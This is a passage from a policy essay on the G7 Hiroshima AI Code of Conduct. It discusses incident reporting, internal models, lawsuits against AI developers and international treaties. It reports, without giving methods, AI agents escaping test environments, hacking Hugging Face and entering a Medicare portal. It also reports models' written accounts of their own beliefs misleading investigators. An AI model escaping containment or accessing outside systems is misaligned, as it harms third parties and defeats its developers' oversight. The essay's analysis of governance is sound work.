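The G7 could adopt the distinction that the OECD's online monitor makes between incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could cause it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack on Hugging Face as an incident. A code that required developers to report hazards as well as incidents would cover a dangerous escape even if it did no damage.

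In September 2026, OpenAI adopted its own deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models. It allows six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit. A break-in at a government agency would probably be one of these cases, so the new deadlines might not have made much difference in the Medicare case.

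According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. It did not learn of three June incidents until August or September. The company has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations, which should shorten the longest stage of the Medicare delay. Outsiders still depend on what companies find and choose to publish. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, draws mostly on public reports for its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

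### Stronger models inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. By then, unreleased models had affected outsiders. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards of public models, and one of the models in Anthropic's tests was an internal research model.

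The Code's duties on testing, risk policies and the security of weights apply before release, as does its ban on substantial risks.

The duty to watch for incidents and misuse is less certain, because it starts "after deployment including placement on the market" and the Code does not define deployment. The wording implies that a model can be deployed without being on the market, so a company whose engineers use a model every day has arguably deployed it. But the company could argue that deployment means release to customers.

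The duties to inform outsiders are weaker still. Developers do not have to publish a report before release, and they need to share information about dangerous abilities only "as appropriate", so a government might not learn that an unreleased model exists. The EU and California, by contrast, have rules that cover some internal use of models.

An AI agent can now reach strangers' computers during training or testing, so a code could attach its main duties to the point at which a model gains access to systems outside the company, rather than to its release. Release made sense as the main trigger when a model could do little harm before customers had it. Under such a code, OpenAI would have needed monitoring and a way to stop its research agent before letting it go online, whether or not it planned to sell the model. Developers could reasonably object to writing a full public report on every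 experimental model, but a short confidential notice to a government testing institute would burden them much less.

### The additions that Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose

Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed a second version of the Code in their 2025 article, more than a year before these incidents became public. They begin with shared definitions, including criteria for an "advanced AI system", such as computing power, the size and quality of the training data, or the types of input and output. These criteria would answer the first question in the table. Even an imperfect threshold would let a company know whether the Code applies to it.

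Their proposed list of risks includes false answers, deepfakes, copyright infringement, job losses, environmental damage, bias and threats to privacy. This would cover everyday harms better than the current list. It would be less useful as a plan for testing, since a developer can measure how often a model invents facts but cannot red-team it for its effect on employment. The list also omits models that act against their developers' wishes. The two scholars also suggest classifying systems by how much harm they could do, which is a better idea. The G7 could then reserve its heaviest duties for the most dangerous systems.

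They also want a clear format for sharing incidents, which they describe as covering problems in "deployed AI systems". Finlay and Bogantes Zamora similarly call for reports of incidents "after deployment". Unless testing counts as deployment, neither proposal would cover Anthropic's incidents or, possibly, the Medicare breach.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. An agent's tool use and written reasoning can both help explain what went wrong. Anthropic could correct its July account because it still had the transcripts. But it had at first relied too heavily on what its models wrote about their own beliefs, which shows why investigators need more than the written reasoning.

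Repeated audits, proposed alongside certification of high-risk systems, would help only if the auditors examined how a company's systems run in practice. An auditor who had only read Irregular's security policy might never have discovered the open connection. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. This is much closer to a useful audit, although Anthropic chose the investigator, and only after the damage had occurred.

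Redress is the one subject on which the Hiroshima texts offer nothing concrete. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that developers and deployers provide ways to settle disputes, and that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof in favour of people harmed by AI. The 2026 incidents strengthen their case, because an organisation that did not notice an intrusion can hardly prove which model was responsible, while the developer has the full record. A voluntary code cannot change the burden of proof in court, but it could include a provision for developers to preserve that record and give the relevant part to whoever was harmed.

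The last major addition would require governments that use AI to have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and independent oversight, for example when a court uses AI to help decide cases. These safeguards are important, but they mostly apply to states as users of AI, so they would fit better in the principles for all AI actors than in a code for developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also suggest extending the Code to other organisations, such as deployers. After the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the G7 should consider including outside testers too.

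### The case for a short, flexible code

The G7 calls the Code a "living document" and its actions a "non-exhaustive list", which developers should apply in proportion to the risk. This approach keeps the text short, so seven governments can agree on it more easily and a small developer can read it without a lawyer. General wording also stays useful as AI changes. The phrase "secure environments" covers an agent that escapes from a test, although the drafters may never have imagined one. A detailed rulebook from 2023 might have covered chatbots thoroughly and left agents out.

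Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept part of this argument and suggest that the Code could sometimes refer to other agreements or recognised standards instead of describing everything in full. For risk management, it could draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or on the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Specialists could then update the details without another G7 negotiation, but the Code would be only as good and as current as those standards.

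Flexibility is most valuable for technical methods, such as how to isolate a test environment, because these will keep changing. It is much harder to justify for duties to other people. A rule such as "Tell the affected organisation within five days of discovering an incident" is far shorter than the Code's section on sharing information, and it would not go out of date when models improve. The same is true of a rule that developers must publish their thresholds before they test. The G7 could add both rules and still have a short code.

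A living document also needs somebody to revise it. The G7 does not appear to have changed the Code's text since October 2023, whereas the OECD revised its questionnaire in 2026. The G7 could therefore put a few firm duties in the Code and let the OECD keep the technical detail current. This would address most of the questions in the table, but not the last one, because the OECD still does not check whether companies' answers are true.

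## How voluntary codes and binding law affect each other

A voluntary code has no sanctions of its own, so any legal force it gains comes from a legislature, a regulator, a contract or a judge.

| Route | What it requires | Use for AI codes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute copies or cites the code | A majority in the legislature | Used in part, in the EU and some US states |
| A regulator accepts the code as a way to comply | A legal duty and a power to recognise codes | Used for the EU's code of practice |
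| A contract or public tender requires it | Terms precise enough for a judge to apply | Available, but without a prominent example |
| A court uses it to judge reasonable care | A victim who sues and can prove what caused the harm | Theoretical |
| A false public promise breaches consumer law | A specific statement that misled people | Before a court in California |

### Statutes and regulators

When a legislature borrows from a voluntary text, it decides how much legal force the borrowed part has. The EU put the Hiroshima Code's list of risks in the preamble of its AI Act, where the list guides interpretation but creates no duty. California gave more force to the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul by requiring large developers, under SB 53, to publish and follow one.

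A statute can also refer to a voluntary text without copying it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law refers to the latest version of the NIST text, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. Copied wording does not update automatically, so if the G7 revised its list of risks, the preamble of the AI Act would stay the same.

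A regulator can accept a voluntary code as a way to comply only if a law imposes a duty and lets companies use codes to show they meet it. The EU AI Act does both, and the European Commission recognised the EU's code of practice in August 2025. The Hiroshima Code does not appear to have this status in any G7 country. A company cannot send the AI Office the report it files with the OECD on the Hiroshima Code in place of the documents the Act requires.

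### Contracts and negligence

Prabhakar and colleagues point out that governments can make voluntary standards a condition of selling to the state. Suppose a public hospital buys a chatbot under a contract that requires the supplier to follow the Hiroshima Code. If the supplier skipped red-teaming, the hospital could sue, but the judge would have to decide how much testing was "appropriate". The hospital would be safer if it attached the supplier's answers to the OECD questionnaire to the contract and made the supplier guarantee them. Normally only the hospital could enforce that guarantee, so a patient who received dangerous advice would need another legal basis for a claim.

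Negligence law might give a voluntary code legal effect. A person who suffers harm has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A code can serve as evidence of what careful developers do, but following it does not prove that a developer took reasonable care. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios, but the court still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A developer that followed a weak code could be held liable for the same reason. No court is known to have used an AI code to judge a developer's care so far.

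### Broken promises under consumer law

California's suit against OpenAI is the main test of the consumer law route. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office cites OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure research environments. But the state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had already escaped the test environment.

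California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

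The case depends on OpenAI's statements about its own conduct rather than on the Hiroshima Code. Federal regulators may also take action. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to an account of an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Other consumer cases have little to do with safety codes. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026).

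### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups filed a much more ambitious case in the same San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They also want to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

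California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds that the plaintiffs rely mainly on the first two categories. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and developing superintelligence. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes the underlying claim as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

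In the suit, the plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a filing for investors, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The suit does not rest on a law that bans powerful models, because neither California nor the federal government has one. The published accounts also do not describe a claim that any company broke the Hiroshima Code, the White House commitments or its own safety framework.

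Bonta's suit uses reassuring statements against a company, and the nonprofits use alarming ones, so a developer might decide to publish less about risk. That would be bad for codes that depend on public reporting, though securities law still requires a company that sells shares to disclose major risks to investors.

As private parties, the plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. The order they want is harder to justify. Hetzscholdt considers their evidence of risk substantial, but argues that they tend to treat incomplete understanding of a model as a lack of control. A judge would also have to decide when one model is "more capable" than another. The White House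 commitments used similar wording without defining it.

A lawsuit can affect companies before any ruling. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without more safeguards. The filing may not have been decisive, since a summer of incidents had given the company other reasons to pause.

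Binding law can also hinder voluntary restraint. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If that claim succeeds, competitors could not agree among themselves to a pause without legal risk. They could still obey a court order or statute that imposed one, because neither is an agreement between competitors. A voluntary code that calls for joint restraint may therefore be legally riskier than a binding rule.

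### Why governments choose rules without legal force

*International Soft Law* (2010), by the American legal scholars Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer, discusses four explanations for why governments would prefer codes if law can do things that codes cannot.

Sometimes states mainly need to coordinate on the same rule, and once they have, none gains by departing from it. A shared format for labelling AI-generated images might work this way. Red-teaming does not, because a developer saves time and money by doing less of it than its competitors.

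Another possible reason for choosing soft law is that when one state punishes another for breaking a treaty, for example with trade restrictions, both usually lose. Binding rules deter more violations, but those that still occur do everyone more harm. States may therefore prefer soft law when they expect violations and do not want to damage a valuable relationship. This explanation is plausible for the G7, whose members are allies and large trading partners.

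Guzman and Meyer's third explanation fits AI best. They argue that states choose soft law when they are unsure whether a rule will suit future conditions. Changing a treaty generally requires its members' consent, whereas an influential state can shift expectations under soft law by changing its own policy. The G7 could not have known in 2023 that agents would break out of test environments three years later. But this flexibility also let the United States change course in 2025 without breaking any promise to its partners.

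The last explanation covers non-binding interpretations of binding rules, such as a tribunal's reasoning in a ruling that formally binds only the two parties. It has little bearing on the Hiroshima Code, which does not interpret a treaty. The theory as a whole also concerns promises between states, whereas the G7 directed its code at companies. It can explain why governments avoided a treaty, but not why each government did or did not pass a domestic law.

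### Do voluntary codes prepare the way for law?

Some argue that a voluntary code prepares the way for domestic law, while others argue that it delays such law. The cases below are relevant to both arguments.

| Government | Voluntary text | Binding safety duties for frontier developers | Another explanation for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Yes | The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 |
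| US federal government | White House commitments, 2023 | Only a reporting order, since revoked | A new president opposed it |
| California and New York | Companies' own safety frameworks | Yes | Congress had passed no law |
| Canada | National code, 2023 | No | Prorogation ended the bill |
| United Kingdom | *Emerging Processes*, 2023 | No | Policy turned to growth and security |
| Japan | National guidelines, 2024 | No | The government leaned towards soft rules from the start |

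The argument that voluntary codes help prepare binding law is based on the premise that they give legislators usable wording and ideas. The preamble of the AI Act and the frameworks in SB 53 both support this premise.

It also assumes that a code gets companies used to certain practices, so a later law costs them less and they resist it less. The evidence for this is mixed. Legislators in California and New York pointed out that the major developers already published frameworks. But companies published fuller ones as the legal deadlines approached, so law was also changing practice. And Meta refused to sign the EU's code even though it had signed the commitments in Seoul.

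The final premise, that governments go on to legislate, is the weakest. Canada, the UK and Japan have not imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers, and in the United States only state legislatures have imposed lasting ones.

### Do they delay it?

The argument that voluntary codes delay binding law rests on the claim that a code makes a problem look solved. Canada offers some support, since its minister for AI kept the voluntary code after the country's AI bill died and did not propose a general replacement for the bill. Swenson reports that President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves. On the other hand, the G7 presented its code as guidance until governments developed more lasting rules, and the White House called its commitments a first step.

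Opponents of regulation must then use the code as an argument against a law. They may well have done so in private, but in public they mainly make other arguments. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China, and the industry objects to different rules in every state. They could make both arguments even if no company had ever signed a pledge.

A voluntary code delays a law only if the law would have come sooner without it, which nobody can observe directly. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued, and it is hard to see how withdrawing the country's voluntary code would have saved it. The EU supported a voluntary code while its own AI law was in progress, and still finished the law.

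The six cases in the table cannot show which argument is right. All the G7 governments endorsed the Hiroshima Code on the same day, so the code alone cannot explain why their policies later differed, and there is no similar country without the code to compare them with. The national texts differ, but those differences could be either a cause or a result of each government's approach to legislation. A government may write a code as a stopgap because it already plans a law, or as a substitute because it dislikes regulation. The governments also watched and copied one another, so the six cases are not independent. Three years is a short time to judge by, and a Democratic Congress could change the American result.

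Internal ministry documents would provide better evidence. A memo advising a minister to drop a bill because companies had signed a code, for example, would strongly support the argument that voluntary codes delay binding law, at least for that country. Until such evidence appears, the argument that codes prepare the way for law is a sound explanation of where legal wording comes from, but neither argument is a reliable way to predict whether a law will pass.

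### Similar topics and separate filings

Even where laws pass, a shared code could help companies if it made the laws work together. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find "a high degree of interoperability" between the Hiroshima Code and the national frameworks of G7 members. They identified the documents in each jurisdiction that most resemble the Code in structure and function, then compared the contents. Choosing similar documents made a good match likely. Most of the matching texts were also voluntary, such as Canada's code and the British processes, so no regulator would have required a filing under them.

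Suppose thieves copy a developer's unreleased model weights, and nobody is hurt. A signatory to the EU's code of practice has five days to report the theft, while SB 53 requires no incident report. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer should share information "as appropriate", and national AI guidance in Japan, Canada and the UK sets no deadline that a regulator could enforce. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might also apply. Nearly all these texts cover incident reporting, but a report filed under the EU code would not satisfy any other authority.

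The overlap saves some work because the developer can investigate the theft once and use the findings in every report, and security that meets the strictest standard will probably meet the others. But one filing can satisfy two regulators only if they agree on what counts as an incident, when the deadline starts and what the form contains, or if one formally accepts the other's form. California and New York are close to such an arrangement, but neither has one with the EU.

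Habuka and Socol de la Osa partly concede the point by describing the current rules as fragmented. Their evidence supports the claim that the texts are compatible, which is weaker than saying they are interoperable. A company that follows the Code is therefore unlikely to break a national rule by doing so.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty could in principle go further than a shared list of topics. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for transparency, accountability, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights are violated through the use of AI.

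The treaty is weakest on private companies. Each party must apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government might therefore try to meet a binding treaty partly with voluntary guidance for developers, provided the guidance actually dealt with the risks.

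The convention also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test like the one that reached Hugging Face might fall under that exception if it exposed personal data, but the parties would have to decide this. They also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

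The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. A country is not bound until it ratifies. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force a little over three months after the fifth. It still had fewer than five in September 2026, when a draft resolution before the Council's parliamentary assembly urged governments to ratify. The earliest it could enter into force was therefore January 2027.

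The G7 finished its code less than six months after its summit. The treaty opened for signature almost a year after that and was still not in force two years later. Once it takes effect, it will bind states, and people harmed by a developer will depend on the laws and remedies their own governments provide.

### The UN call and the countries outside the G7

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would fill the largest gap in the Hiroshima Code. But the Secretary-General cannot make law, and the framework could be a treaty, a declaration or another set of principles. A treaty within a year would be very fast, given how long the Council of Europe's convention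 has taken with far fewer governments.

The UN's advantage is that almost every country belongs to it, whereas the G7 countries are home to about a tenth of the world's people. Natorski observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Only the G7 members had joined all seven.

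One objection is that the G7 has no right to set rules for everyone. A developer's decision in San Francisco can affect a hospital in Nairobi, but Kenyans had no say in the Hiroshima Code. Governments outside the G7 can join the Friends Group, but they can only support a text that others have finished. When the group launched, most of its members already belonged to the OECD.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa reply that the G7 has the economic and regulatory power to influence developers, and that most companies building advanced AI are based in its member countries. They add that because its members are democracies, the group can build on human rights where bodies with undemocratic members may not be able to.

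The point about companies is strong but has weakened. By mid-2026, independent assessments placed leading Chinese systems only about three to eight months behind the best closed American models, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, so a code without China leaves out developers close to the frontier. The democratic argument is also limited because G7 governments answer to their own voters, not to people elsewhere who use or are affected by the same models.

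Governments do not need other countries' consent to ask companies on their own territory to test models and protect model weights, and people in other countries benefit when those companies comply. But the G7 would need much broader consent to make its code a global benchmark, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa hope. It could start seeking that consent by giving the Friends Group a formal role in the next revision, before the text is final.
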